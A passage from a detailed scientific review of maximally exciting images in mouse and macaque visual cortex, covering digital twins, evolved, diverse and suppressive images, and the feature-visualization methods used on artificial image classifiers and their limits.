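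To find the strongest Gabor for each neuron, the researchers ran a grid of Gabors through the twin, varying position, size, orientation, stripe width and stripe phase, and took the one with the highest predicted response. They showed these Gabors and the MEIs to one of the five mice. Of its 150 neurons, 131 responded more to the MEI, 93 of them significantly, while two responded significantly more to the Gabor. If these cells followed either textbook model, the best Gabor should have done about as well as any other image.

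The gap between 62% for Gabors and 30% for linear filters may mean that linear filters excite the neurons more than Gabors do, since a linear filter can take any shape that suits the cell. But the linear-filter figure pools data from five mice and the Gabor figure comes from one, so the gap may also reflect differences between the animals. The number of repeats does not explain it, because the comparison with linear filters had more repeats on average and should have detected smaller differences.

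Another possible objection is that the twin itself chose the Gabors. It was trained only on photographs, so it may have misjudged how a cell responds to stripes, and the grid search could then have missed the Gabor that the cell responds to most. The study therefore shows only that the Gabor the twin rated best does not match the MEI. Searching for the best Gabor in the living animal would have been more convincing, but it would have taken much more recording time.

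### The MEI against photographs

The same mouse also saw masked photograph patches that the twin had selected for each neuron from 5,000 new pictures. Many of these patches resembled the neuron's MEI. The MEI evoked the stronger response in 114 of the 150 neurons, and the difference was significant in 52. Eleven neurons responded significantly more to the photograph patch. Chance alone would produce about four, so at least a few neurons in this mouse seem to respond more to a natural patch than to the image designed to excite them most.

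The twin predicted a larger advantage for the MEIs than the recordings showed. In its predictions, only 1.6% of the masked photographs reached half of the response to the MEI, and 0.04%, or two in 5,000, reached three quarters of it. In the animal, 36 of the 150 neurons responded no more strongly to the MEI than to the best patch. Noise accounts for part of this discrepancy. The search procedure probably accounts for another part, because an optimizer selects the image with the highest predicted response and so tends to pick images for which the prediction is too high. Selecting the best of 5,000 photographs introduces the same kind of bias, but a gradient search over all pixels has far more possible images to choose from, and so more chances to find the twin's errors.

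Walker and colleagues conclude that the features in the MEIs, such as corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, occur often in natural scenes. They base this on how closely the natural patches resemble the MEIs and on having needed only 5,000 photographs to find them. However, at the position of one neuron's receptive field, only about two photographs in 5,000 are predicted to excite the neuron nearly as much as its MEI, though a single scene has many positions where the pattern could appear. Because these patterns turn up in unaltered photographs and excite the neurons almost as much there, they are unlikely to be artefacts of the optimization.

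The researchers also removed the mask and showed each neuron the whole photograph from which its best patch came. The MEI excited 102 of 150 neurons more strongly than the photograph did, 62 of them significantly, while the photograph excited 11 significantly more strongly. Compared with the test against masked patches, fewer neurons responded more to the MEI, but more of the differences were significant, possibly because the surroundings of a patch lower the response of some cells and raise it in others, which would widen the differences in both directions. The two comparisons took place in separate sessions, so some of the change could also come from the mouse's state on the day.

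### Driving one site while its neighbours stay quiet

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, recorded from sites in macaque V4, where a site is the spot recorded by one electrode and may include several neighbouring cells. Their model was task-driven, meaning that it took its visual features from an artificial network that other researchers had already trained. They used the model to synthesize images for chosen sites.

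Bashivan and colleagues aimed, among other things, to push the activity of a chosen site beyond the levels that occur naturally. MEIs are designed for the same purpose, and the comparison is demanding because the synthesized image has to evoke more spikes than natural images do. They report that their images predictably pushed targeted sites beyond those levels.

The other goal was to control many sites at once, for example by making one site fire strongly while the others stay quiet. The two-pixel neuron helps show why this is harder. Suppose site A has the filter (3, 4) and a neighbouring site B has the filter (4, 3). The best image for A is (0.6, 0.8), which gives A a drive of 5 but also gives B a drive of 4.8, because the two filters are similar. The best image for A that leaves B at zero is (−0.6, 0.8), and it drives A at only 1.4, or 28% of its maximum. The more similar the two filters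 are, the more of A's response the experimenter has to give up to keep B quiet.

Real V4 sites respond nonlinearly, which leaves more room to excite one without the others. But the model must then predict both what will excite the target and what will not excite each of its neighbours, and an error about any one site can make the image fail. Bashivan and colleagues report independent control of whole populations, including sites with overlapping receptive fields, and describe it as unprecedented but "not yet perfect". They expect more accurate networks to give more accurate control.

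Unlike the mouse study, this work has a practical aim, which is to use images to change the activity of chosen neurons without electrodes or drugs. DiCarlo's laboratory has since moved to higher visual areas. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) investigate whether altering what an animal sees can modulate target neurons deep in the brain without affecting nearby neurons.

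### Images evolved without a model

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) let the neurons' own responses guide the search, which avoids errors that a digital twin can introduce. They used XDream, which combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm, on six macaques with electrodes in inferotemporal cortex (IT). Each experiment began with 40 grey textures. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second while the monkey fixated on a point, and its score was the number of spikes shortly afterwards, minus the background. The algorithm kept the ten best of the generator's input codes unchanged and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating good ones. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey kept looking.

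The researchers ran 46 such experiments on single cells and small groups of cells, and the response to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of them. The average rise ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. The researchers also mixed in a fixed set of ordinary reference pictures, and the response to these stayed level or fell slightly in most experiments. This suggests the neurons had not simply become more active over the session.

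A rising response shows that the search worked, but not that the evolved image excites the neuron more than ordinary pictures do. To test that, Ponce and colleagues compared the highest response to any evolved image with the highest response to any reference picture, using 108 reference pictures in some experiments and 2,550 in others. The response to the evolved image was significantly higher in 24 of the 46 experiments and significantly lower in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference.

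One weakness of this comparison is that the highest of many noisy responses will be high partly through luck, and a run of 250 generations with 40 images each has 10,000 presentations. Repeated measurements are safer. Two days after an experiment on one cell in IT, Ponce and colleagues showed it 2,550 natural images and the best evolved image from each generation, 10 to 12 times each. Images from later generations evoked larger responses than those from earlier ones, and the evolved images were the strongest stimuli. The evolved images are hard to describe, but they resemble a brown object against a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown area with several dark spots. Three runs on this cell on different days ended with similar images. Five of the ten natural images that excited the cell most showed the head and torso of a monkey, so the evolved images and the photographs seem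 to reflect the same preference.

In one of the few experiments in which natural images evoked a stronger response than the evolved ones, the natural images were photographs of an animal-care worker whom the monkeys saw every day, wearing the mask and gown that the laboratory requires. The photographs' advantage averaged only about four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum. The evolved images somewhat resembled the masked person, so the search had come close to the site's peak response without reaching it.

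Ponce and colleagues also checked the method against independent measurements of what neurons in V1 prefer. In a seventh monkey, they ran six experiments, evolving images for one single cell and three multi-cell sites, and separately measured each one's preferred orientation using gratings (plain striped patterns). The orientations in the part of the evolved image inside the receptive field correlated with the measured preferences at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 when the pairs were shuffled. The match was significant in five of the six experiments. In the artificial network CaffeNet, most of the evolved images activated their units more strongly than every one of more than 1.4 million photographs.

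The V1 check is compatible with the mouse results because it compared only orientation. An image can contain mainly the orientation that a grating test predicts and still have corners or textures that no Gabor has, and the check would have missed these. The check also involved a different species and only a handful of recording sites.

If an evolved image captures what a cell responds to, pictures that resemble it should excite the cell more than pictures that do not. Ponce and colleagues measured resemblance by correlating the activity that two pictures produced in a late layer of AlexNet, the network on which CaffeNet is based. For each of several cells in three monkeys, they picked ten photographs close to the evolved image, ten at a middle distance and ten from the far end, and showed them in the same session. The evolved images evoked the strongest responses, the nearest photographs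 came next, and the middle and far ones evoked the weakest. Each step away typically lowered the response by 6 to 21 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. These results give some evidence that an evolved image can help predict a cell's responses to other pictures, though the groups are coarse, and the researchers say that the result does not make this layer the best model of IT.

They found a limit to this in two of the monkeys. They showed three natural and three evolved images at different positions, sizes and rotations, and checked whether a cell's order of preference among them stayed the same. The order was more stable for the natural images. A cell may therefore look more tolerant of such changes when tested with images that excite it only moderately than with images close to its best.

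Another set of experiments guided the evolution with the average response of an array of up to 32 sites. Responses rose at 61% of sites in one monkey, 93% in another and 99.5% in a third. The goal was to raise all the responses together, which is much easier than separating them, as Bashivan and colleagues tried to do, particularly where neighbouring sites have similar preferences.

In a comparison relevant to digital twins, Ponce and colleagues found that evolved images could drive cells better than images highly optimized on convolutional network models of the neurons, which they considered the best models then available. One would expect this if errors in the models made the designed images less effective, since the live search doesn't rely on a model of the cell. Models have improved since 2019, so the result may be different today.

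### Single neurons in macaque V4

Most of the recording sites in the monkey experiments so far pooled several cells, which can hide differences in what each cell responds to. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, ran the closed loop on single cells in V4. Over 100 recording sessions with two monkeys, they inserted a thin probe with 32 electrodes into the cortex and isolated 1,224 neurons by the shape of their spikes. In each session, the monkeys saw 9,000 to 12,000 greyscale photographs.

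The twin took its features from an image classifier, a version of ResNet-50 built to resist adversarial examples, and the researchers fitted only a small readout for each neuron. Its predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the neurons' mean responses to repeated photographs. Squaring that gives 0.18, so the twin accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in a typical V4 neuron's mean response. Some of the shortfall comes from noise left in the means.

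The researchers placed the probe anew in every session, so they could not return to the same cells the next day and had to record, fit the readout, design the images and show them within one day. In each session they picked the six cells whose responses the twin predicted best. Afterwards they checked that they were still recording from the same cells by comparing spike shapes and responses to the same photographs. The final analysis covers 55 neurons from 24 sessions with one monkey. Six cells per session would make 144 candidates, so most appear to have dropped out, presumably because the researchers could not match them with confidence.

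Willeke and colleagues compared each neuron's MEI with the seven photograph crops that had the highest predicted responses out of 5,000 new pictures, matched to the MEI in size, position and contrast. They showed every image 20 times. On average across the 55 neurons, the MEI evoked a significantly stronger response than the crops. It also evoked a stronger response than images designed for other neurons, so the effect was specific to the neuron and did not come from a general property of optimized images, such as strong contrast.

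They also tested whether the twin predicted responses to designed images as accurately as responses to ordinary photographs. For the 55 neurons, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.61 both for photographs and for the MEIs and crops. The twin predicts these neurons unusually well, since the overall average correlation was 0.43. The result is therefore encouraging for the twin's best cases, but it is little evidence about neurons whose responses to photographs the twin predicts badly.

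*eLife* published the work as an unrevised preprint with public reviews. The reviewers raised concerns about the small closed-loop sample and asked why the researchers tested only ResNet-50. One worried that the MEIs could reflect ResNet-50's architecture and training images more than the biology of V4. The recordings partly address this worry, because an MEI that drives its neuron more strongly than the best photographs the twin could find is effective despite any influence from the network. The recordings cannot show that a different network would have produced a similar image, and several different images may well excite the same neuron strongly.

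The objection is stronger against another claim in the paper. Willeke and colleagues report that V4 neurons fall into groups with similar MEIs, such as oriented fur, grids, curves and eye-like patterns, and that these groups resemble features in artificial image classifiers. But the MEIs themselves came from an artificial image classifier, so some resemblance was to be expected, and the reviewers call the argument possibly circular. They also question the claim that neurons along one probe have similar preferences, which would suggest that V4 has an organization running through its depth. When 25 people compared pairs of image sets, they picked the set from a single recording session in 73% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. However, electrodes on the same probe can share electrical noise, and the reviewers want the researchers to rule this out as the cause of the similarity. The *eLife*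 assessment calls the evidence "generally solid" and asks for additional controls on both points.

These claims about groups and depth rest on the MEIs of 1,224 neurons, but the closed-loop analysis included fewer than 5% of them. For the others, the MEI is still a prediction of the twin, and on average the twin predicts those neurons less well than the tested ones.

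## What can be tested on neurons besides a single best image?

An MEI shows only the peak of a neuron's response. Quite different images may excite the neuron almost as much, others may push its activity below its resting level, and the response to any image can change with the surroundings or with the animal's state. Researchers can look for each of these effects by changing the goal of the image search. They have shown some of the resulting images to living animals and tested others only in a digital twin.

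### Different images that excite the same neuron

To find a neuron's invariances without guessing them in advance, Ding and colleagues designed 20 images for each neuron in mouse V1 that should all excite it while differing from one another as much as possible. They call these varied exciting inputs (VEIs), which also go by the name diverse exciting inputs. The search minimizes

L = (1/n) Σ max(c − r_i / r_MEI, 0) − λ min d(I_i, I_j)

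Here r_i is the twin's predicted response to image I_i, r_MEI is its predicted response to the MEI, n is 20 and c is 0.85. The first term penalizes only images that evoke less than 85% of the MEI's response. In the second term, d is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images inside the neuron's mask, and the minimum is the distance between the two most similar images in the set. Rewarding the average distance instead would let the images form a few tight clusters far apart. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Ding and colleagues tried many values of λ for each neuron and kept the set from the largest one at which all 20 images still reached 85%.

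The 85% threshold leaves some slack for an LN neuron, although it has only one best direction. If its response grows in proportion to the drive, an image can point almost 32 degrees away from the filter and still reach 85%, because the cosine of that angle is about 0.85. Twenty images will therefore differ somewhat even for a neuron with no invariance. Ding and colleagues correct for this with a diversity index:

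D = (d − d_lower) / (d_upper − d_lower)

The average distance between a neuron's VEIs is d, and the two bounds are the same average for simulated, noiseless LN-type and energy-type cells. The index is therefore 0 for LN-type cells and 1 for energy-type cells. The 10,228 real neurons, from 14 mice, spread continuously between these values.

The team then tested the VEIs in vivo in eight mice, on 500 neurons picked at random from those with high diversity indices. They showed each of the 20 images once and averaged the responses. The VEIs evoked 75% of the response to the MEI, compared with the 85% that the twin predicted. In a further experiment on 149 neurons in two mice, they showed ten VEIs 20 times each and got nearly the same average, 74%. They estimated statistically that a typical single VEI evokes 64 to 73% of the MEI's response. The VEIs probably fell short of the prediction because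 the search pushes each image as far from the others as the twin allows, and the twin overestimates the response to some of the resulting images.

Whether 75% is a lot depends on how quickly the response falls when the image changes in other ways. Ding and colleagues therefore made two sets of control images that were closer to the MEI, pixel by pixel, than any of the VEIs. One set changed the MEI in random directions and the other consisted of natural image patches. Across 318 neurons in five mice, the random changes evoked 55% of the response to the VEIs, and the natural patches evoked 63%. A neuron thus tolerates large changes in some directions but not smaller changes in others, and the twin had correctly predicted which directions the neuron tolerates. The researchers also checked that the mouse's visual system can tell VEIs apart, since differences too fine for a mouse to see would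 not be evidence of invariance. A classifier given only the activity of the V1 population identified which of two VEIs the mouse was viewing with a median accuracy of 80%, where chance is 50%.

### A description that generates its own test images

Some neurons had nearly identical VEIs, and a small group had VEIs that differed only in the position of their stripes, like those of textbook complex cells. Many others showed what Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance. One part of the receptive field responds well only to a fixed pattern, while the other responds well to almost any patch of a particular texture, so the texture can shift there without weakening the response much.

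This is a claim about what the neuron encodes (description truth), and the researchers tested it by building new images from the description alone. They copied the fixed part from the MEI and filled the variable part with random crops of a texture optimized for the neuron. In the animals, these images evoked 86% of the response to the original VEIs. Images based on a simpler description, in which the texture can shift across the whole receptive field, evoked only 31%. The recordings therefore supported the first description over a plausible alternative, which the response to an MEI could not have done.

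Blanking out the variable part of the MEI reduced the response to 33% of its original level, while blanking out the fixed part reduced it only to 74%. The team also tested neurons picked at random from the reliable and well-predicted cells, which made up about 79% of those in a recording, and reports that the findings held for them too. VEIs made with a different network architecture or search method resembled the originals, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of one digital twin.

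Ding and colleagues suggest that bipartite neurons help the mouse find the edges of objects, but their evidence comes only from the twin. They took bird photographs in which people had marked the outline of the bird, replaced the bird and the background with different gratings, and searched for the crop that each model neuron responded to most. Of 1,200 model neurons, 99.1% preferred a crop that contained a boundary between two gratings, whereas 83% of simulated LN-type cells preferred a single grating. The variable part usually preferred finer detail than the fixed part. They compare this to the high-low frequency detectors that interpretability researchers have found in artificial image classifiers, which respond to coarse patterns on one side and fine patterns on the other. This comparison is less circular than the one between V4 neurons and image classifiers, because this twin learned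 its features from the mouse's responses rather than from a classification task.

### Images that suppress a neuron

The same search can instead find the least exciting input (LEI), the image that a twin predicts will drive a neuron least. The LEI is meaningful only if the neuron is active to begin with, because a firing rate cannot go below zero. For example, an LN neuron with the filter (3, 4) might be silent when the screen is grey. The image (−0.6, −0.8) gives it a drive of −5, but it is also silent for (−1, 0), (0, −1) and every other image with a drive of zero or less, which is half of all possible images. The search cannot choose between these images because they all produce the same response.

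If we add a constant of 5 to the drive, the neuron fires at 5 when the screen is grey. The best image raises the response to 10, the image (−1, 0) lowers it to 2, and (−0.6, −0.8) is the only image within the norm limit that brings it to zero. This neuron has a unique LEI, but it is the MEI with light and dark swapped, so it adds no information. The LEI is also uninformative for an energy-model neuron, because the response is lowest for any image that contains neither of the neuron's two Gabors, and those images may have nothing else in common.

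In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) found that many real neurons fit neither pattern. They recorded spikes from 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, in two monkeys for each area, and trained twins on the responses. Recording spikes with electrodes suits this question better than calcium imaging, because a dip from a few spikes to none would be hard to see in fluorescence. The team kept a neuron only if the twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with its mean responses to repeated test images, which left 98% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of the V4 neurons.

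To find which neurons had room for suppression, the researchers predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs and measured how lopsided the distribution of responses was. Some neurons responded strongly to a few images and barely to the rest. Others, which the researchers call non-sparse, had a higher baseline and varied both above and below it. In V4, 168 of the 205 remaining neurons counted as non-sparse. The researchers acknowledge that they drew the dividing line for convenience, since neurons varied continuously between the two types.

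For the non-sparse neurons, the team designed LEIs by gradient search and also selected the photographs with the lowest predicted responses. Both sets of images showed coherent patterns. A V1 neuron's suppressive images could differ from its preferred ones in orientation, in the width or position of the stripes, or in texture. In V4, the patterns were particular contours, colours and textures, and the images with the lowest responses were about as similar to one another as those with the highest. Karantzas and colleagues call this dual-feature selectivity, because one feature raises the neuron's activity and another lowers it. They saw no consistent relation between the two features, so one cannot guess a neuron's LEI from its MEI. They found similar pairs of features in twins of mouse V1 and two neighbouring areas.

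The researchers checked this in vivo with photographs rather than the synthesized LEIs. The monkeys had already seen these photographs, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4, but the twins had not been trained on them. In non-sparse neurons, the photograph with the lowest predicted response tended to evoke activity below baseline. In sparse neurons, its recorded response ranked almost anywhere, as one would expect of cells with nothing to suppress. This is good evidence that the twins can predict suppression by ordinary pictures, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for images pushed to an extreme by optimization, where a twin is most likely to err.

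Karantzas and colleagues checked those images on a second twin of each area. The second V1 twin had the same architecture but different starting weights, and the second V4 twin had a different architecture and learned from the recordings alone. Both ranked the LEIs among the least exciting images, which makes an error specific to one network less likely. However, the two twins in each pair learned from the same recordings and could share any gap in them. The team also gave all images the same norm within the receptive field, but they acknowledge that this does not fully equalize contrast for a nonlinear cell, so some of the suppression may be a contrast effect. Suppressive features also vary in how easily they can be put into words. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) found, in tests on the twins alone, that images made from a written description strongly suppressed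 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56% of V1 neurons.

### What surrounds the image

Outside its mask an MEI is grey, but in a natural scene that area is full of other patterns. These patterns may evoke no response alone but still change the neuron's response to whatever lies in its receptive field, an effect known as contextual modulation. Classic experiments with gratings found that surrounding stripes suppress a neuron more when they are parallel to the stripes in the centre than when they are at right angles to them.

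In *Statistics of natural scenes shape contextual modulation in the visual cortex*, Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues used a digital twin of mouse V1 to search for images that, when placed around a neuron's best image, would raise or lower its predicted response. Recordings from mice shown these images confirmed both predictions. The surrounds that strengthened the response looked like natural continuations of the centre image past the edge of the receptive field, while those that weakened it were unlikely to appear around that image in a natural scene. The same search in a twin of macaque V1 gave similar results.

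This seems to contradict the classic finding, since extending a grating into the surround also continues the pattern. Both twins predicted the responses to gratings accurately, so the disagreement does not come from a failure to capture the classic effect. A more likely explanation is that most of these neurons do not prefer gratings. Many mouse V1 neurons prefer corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, and continuing a grating does not complete any of those. *Pattern completion and disruption characterize contextual modulation in mouse visual cortex*, an earlier version of the work by Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues, argued that the results do not fit theories in which the surround suppresses whatever it makes redundant. The later version proposes instead that a neuron's activity reflects how probable its preferred feature is, given the surroundings. A surround that continues the pattern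 makes the feature more probable and so raises the response.

If a designed surround can strengthen a neuron's response to its MEI, the MEI on grey is the most exciting image for that neuron only within the area that the mask covers.

### What state the animal is in

Walker and colleagues' twin cannot represent how a neuron's preferences change with the animal's state. In *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, Franke, Willeke and colleagues (2022) showed coloured natural scenes to mice and found that V1 neurons' preference shifted towards ultraviolet light during active periods.

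They traced the shift to the eye. An active mouse has wider pupils, which let in more light, so the retina relies more on its cones and less on its rods. Mouse rods respond best to green light, while many cones respond best to ultraviolet. Pupil size and behaviour normally change together, so the researchers also used drugs to change pupil size. The result is therefore supported by an experiment in living animals as well as by a model.

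A greyscale MEI could not have revealed this, and a colour MEI from a twin that only scales responses would blend the two preferences. The finding also shows that a cortical neuron's measured preference reflects everything that happens to the light and the signal before they reach the cell. A twin trained on the recordings learns the combined effect, so a correct prediction does not show how much of the selectivity arises in the cortex.

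### Images that tell groups of neurons apart

Biologists would like to sort neurons into types by what they respond to, but MEIs are not ideal for this. If one type has the filter (3, 4) and another has (4, 3), each type's best image also drives the other strongly, so a cell's response to either image reveals little about its type. The image (−0.7, 0.7) is a good test of type, even though it is a poor stimulus for both. It gives the first type a drive of 0.7 and the second a drive of −0.7, so only the first responds.

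Burg and colleagues (2024), in *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It starts from a provisional grouping of the neurons and searches for an image for each group that should excite its members but not the other groups. It then moves each neuron to the group whose image suits it best, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. They applied it to models of the mouse retina, the marmoset retina and macaque V4, and it recovered functional groups in all three. The search and the regrouping both use predicted responses, so this is mainly an in silico result. Burg and colleagues expect that experimenters could show the images early in a recording and identify cells within minutes, without training a twin first.

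An algorithm of this kind will return groups whether or not the neurons fall into distinct types. The retina has well-established types, but the cortex may not. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) tested this by adding a term to a twin's training that pulls neurons into clusters. If clear types exist, the term should improve the twin's predictions or make the groups more consistent across training runs. The results for mouse V1 instead supported a continuum among excitatory neurons. A most discriminative image for a V1 group may therefore mark a region of that continuum rather than a distinct cell type. The paper recommends combining responses with the cells' shape and genes, since even in the retina, types defined by responses alone are coarser than those based on several kinds of data.

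### How much the extra images add to the description

Karantzas and colleagues directly estimated how much suppression adds. They measured how similar about 200,000 computer-rendered images were to a V4 neuron's most and least activating images, using DreamSim, a network that other researchers had tuned to match human judgements of similarity. They then fitted a linear combination of the two similarities to the twin's predicted responses. On average, it explained 23% of the variation for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones. With random images in place of both sets of reference images, it explained only 4% and 2%. Replacing only the least activating images made the fit worse for non-sparse neurons and hardly changed it for sparse ones.

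The suppressive feature therefore adds information about neurons with a baseline to suppress, but the two extremes together leave about three quarters of the variation unexplained. Some of that gap may come from DreamSim, which suits human judgments of similarity and may not reflect which images a macaque neuron responds to similarly. The rest must come from how the neuron responds to images that resemble neither extreme.

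Researchers can also compare a neuron's invariance with the wiring of the cortex. The MICrONS dataset contains recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in one mouse and an electron-microscope reconstruction of their connections. Ding and colleagues computed VEIs for 19 of these neurons and for 570 neurons that receive synapses from them, using a twin built on Wang and colleagues' foundation model. They tested the method in vivo in three other mice, where VEIs from a twin made in the same way evoked 80% of the MEI's response. The receiving neurons' diversity indices were on average 0.16 higher than those of the neurons that supplied them. For control pairs, whose branches run close together without forming a synapse, the difference was 0.14.

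Hubel and Wiesel proposed decades ago that cells tolerant of a stripe's position get their input from cells that are not, and the result fits that proposal. The gap between 0.16 and 0.14 is small, though statistically significant (P = 0.04), and it is based on only 19 input neurons in one animal. Still, the analysis compares known connections with measured tolerance, which makes it a more direct test of mechanism than measuring how strongly one image excites one cell.

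## How does feature visualization work in artificial networks, and when does it mislead?

Feature visualization applies the MEI search to a unit in an artificial network, and a researcher inspects the resulting image to judge what the unit responds to. An artificial unit is much easier to study than a living neuron because it gives the same response every time it receives the same image, and a computer can calculate its response to every photograph in a large collection. Researchers can therefore test whether a visualization helps people predict how the unit behaves on other images. In tests so far, visualizations have helped less than their appearance suggests.

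### From gradient ascent to generator networks

The simplest way to study a unit is to run many photographs through the network and see which ones activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues list several problems with this method. If the top photographs show birds on branches, the researcher can't tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The collection may not contain the pattern that would activate the unit most. Researchers usually inspect only the top nine photographs, and these may all be of one kind even if the unit responds to several. One unit in CaffeNet, for example, responds to both human and lion faces.

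In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues used gradient ascent to look for the input that maximizes a unit's activity. According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), they applied the method to networks such as the deep belief network, which learns from unlabelled data. They wrote that the resulting pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", but doubted that units in higher layers would still have a simple representation once the images became larger.

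Without an image prior, the search often ends in noise, as it can in a digital twin. For the CaffeNet unit that stands for "bell pepper", Nguyen and colleagues show a noise pattern that the network classifies as a bell pepper. Most of the later work on feature visualization therefore went into the image prior. In its usual form, the search has to

maximize a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activity and R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural in some way. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* penalized extreme pixel values. Other researchers penalized the total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of only 1, although both rows have the same brightness and contrast. The penalty therefore favours smooth areas over speckle.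 *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new constraints, including a slight blur at every step, because earlier versions had produced less recognizable images.

These constraints make small patches of the image look more natural but barely affect its overall layout. A visualization of the "bell pepper" unit may contain pieces of several peppers scattered over the image. One explanation is that the network learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, because they were enough to tell peppers from other things. Another is that a search that changes single pixels can raise the activity more easily by adding another patch of skin than by assembling a whole pepper. We can't tell from the image which explanation is right.

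In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues searched over the input code of a generator network instead of over pixels. XDream later used the same kind of network to evolve images for neurons. The resulting images had more natural colours and a coherent layout, but those for any one unit varied little and resembled the photographs that activated it most. Because the generator had learned to produce images that look like photographs, it might produce a whole pepper for a unit that responds only to the skin.

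A probabilistic version of the method, which the same group proposed, makes this problem easier to see. It treats the search as drawing samples from images that are both likely in themselves and likely to belong to the chosen class y. Each step is

x_new = x + ε₁ ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

The first gradient moves the image towards one that the network assigns to the class. The second moves it towards images that are likely under the prior, and the noise term adds variety. With ε₂ at zero, the search has no prior and tends to end in the kind of noise that the "bell pepper" unit produced. As ε₂ grows, the image becomes more realistic, but more of it comes from the prior and less from the network under study. A viewer who sees only the finished image can't separate the two contributions.

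Because p(y | x) is the probability of one class relative to all the others, this version, unlike plain maximization, also favours images that are specific to the chosen unit. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope that looks like an impala. An image that maximizes the "hartebeest" unit is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, so it may not show what distinguishes hartebeests.

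### The 2017 recipe and the method today

Most later studies tested the version of feature visualization that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described in *Feature Visualization*. They found that simple methods without a learned generator could produce state-of-the-art images, and that the remaining difficulties were often optimization problems with standard solutions. One of these methods is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before every step. Some pixel noise activates a unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters, and a shift of a few pixels removes its effect, so the search favours patterns that survive such changes. They could also generate several images for the same unit and make them differ from one another, to show different things the unit responds to.

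Olah and his co-authors visualized every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception-V1. Google Research's accompanying post, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns, parts and finally objects. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two activates a unit. Olah and his co-authors argued that optimization instead "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations", because the search has no reason to draw a face if the eye is enough. They added that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding of a network.

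Researchers had tuned this recipe on GoogLeNet, and it worked less well on deeper networks. In 2023, Fel and colleagues proposed a constraint meant to need less tuning. It fixes the strength of every spatial frequency at its average in real photographs and lets the search change only the phases, which determine where the light and dark parts of each frequency fall. The image therefore has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as the average photograph. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still counts this method among those with hand-chosen constraints, which may introduce biases from outside the network.

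Newer priors exist, but researchers still use the older techniques. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) starts from the 2009 formulation almost unchanged. *SALVE* (2025) combines a penalty on large pixel values, a total variation penalty and random transformations, but uses them to visualize the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. *SALVE* targets these features because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. If the features are more specific than the units, one picture should describe a feature better than it describes a unit.

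The newest priors come from diffusion models, which many current text-to-image systems use to generate images. *A Distributional View* describes two methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, that search for text prompts that make the diffusion model draw images activating the unit. The images look natural, but a prompt can't express everything about a picture, so some information about the unit is lost. The paper proposes its own method, EnergyDPS, to avoid this loss. More realistic images make the problem with priors more pressing, because a diffusion model can draw a convincing photograph of almost anything.

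*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies feature visualization to a medical network that classifies tissue and cancer types in microscope images. The paper warns that the images depend on the architecture, the chosen layer and the search settings, and that readers should not take them for faithful reconstructions of how the network decides.

### Do visualizations pass through the layers as photographs do?

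Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations no longer match its behaviour on natural images, while its accuracy hardly changes. They concluded that auditors who did not train the network cannot rely on its feature visualizations.

Most networks are not designed to deceive anyone, so it matters more whether the mismatch also occurs in ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a good visualization of a "cat" unit should contain typical cat features, and should therefore activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. If it activates the "cat" unit strongly but through different units, it does not explain how the network recognizes cats.

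They tested this on an unmodified Inception-V1 with visualizations made by the 2017 method. They chose units in the last layer because the network's designers assigned each one a class, so its correct description is known. This is rarely true of a unit in a middle layer or of a neuron. They picked ten of the 1,000 classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and recorded the activity that every image caused in the network's 138 layers and sublayers. They took the photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, the dataset used to train the network, and left out any that the network misclassified.

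For each layer, the team compared three kinds of pairs. Two photographs of the same class give the highest similarity one could hope for, and two photographs of different classes give the similarity of unrelated images. The third kind pairs a photograph with a visualization of the same class. The measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activity values in the two images instead of their exact size. A complete comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the team used a sample of the pairs. They then rescaled the results to

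score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

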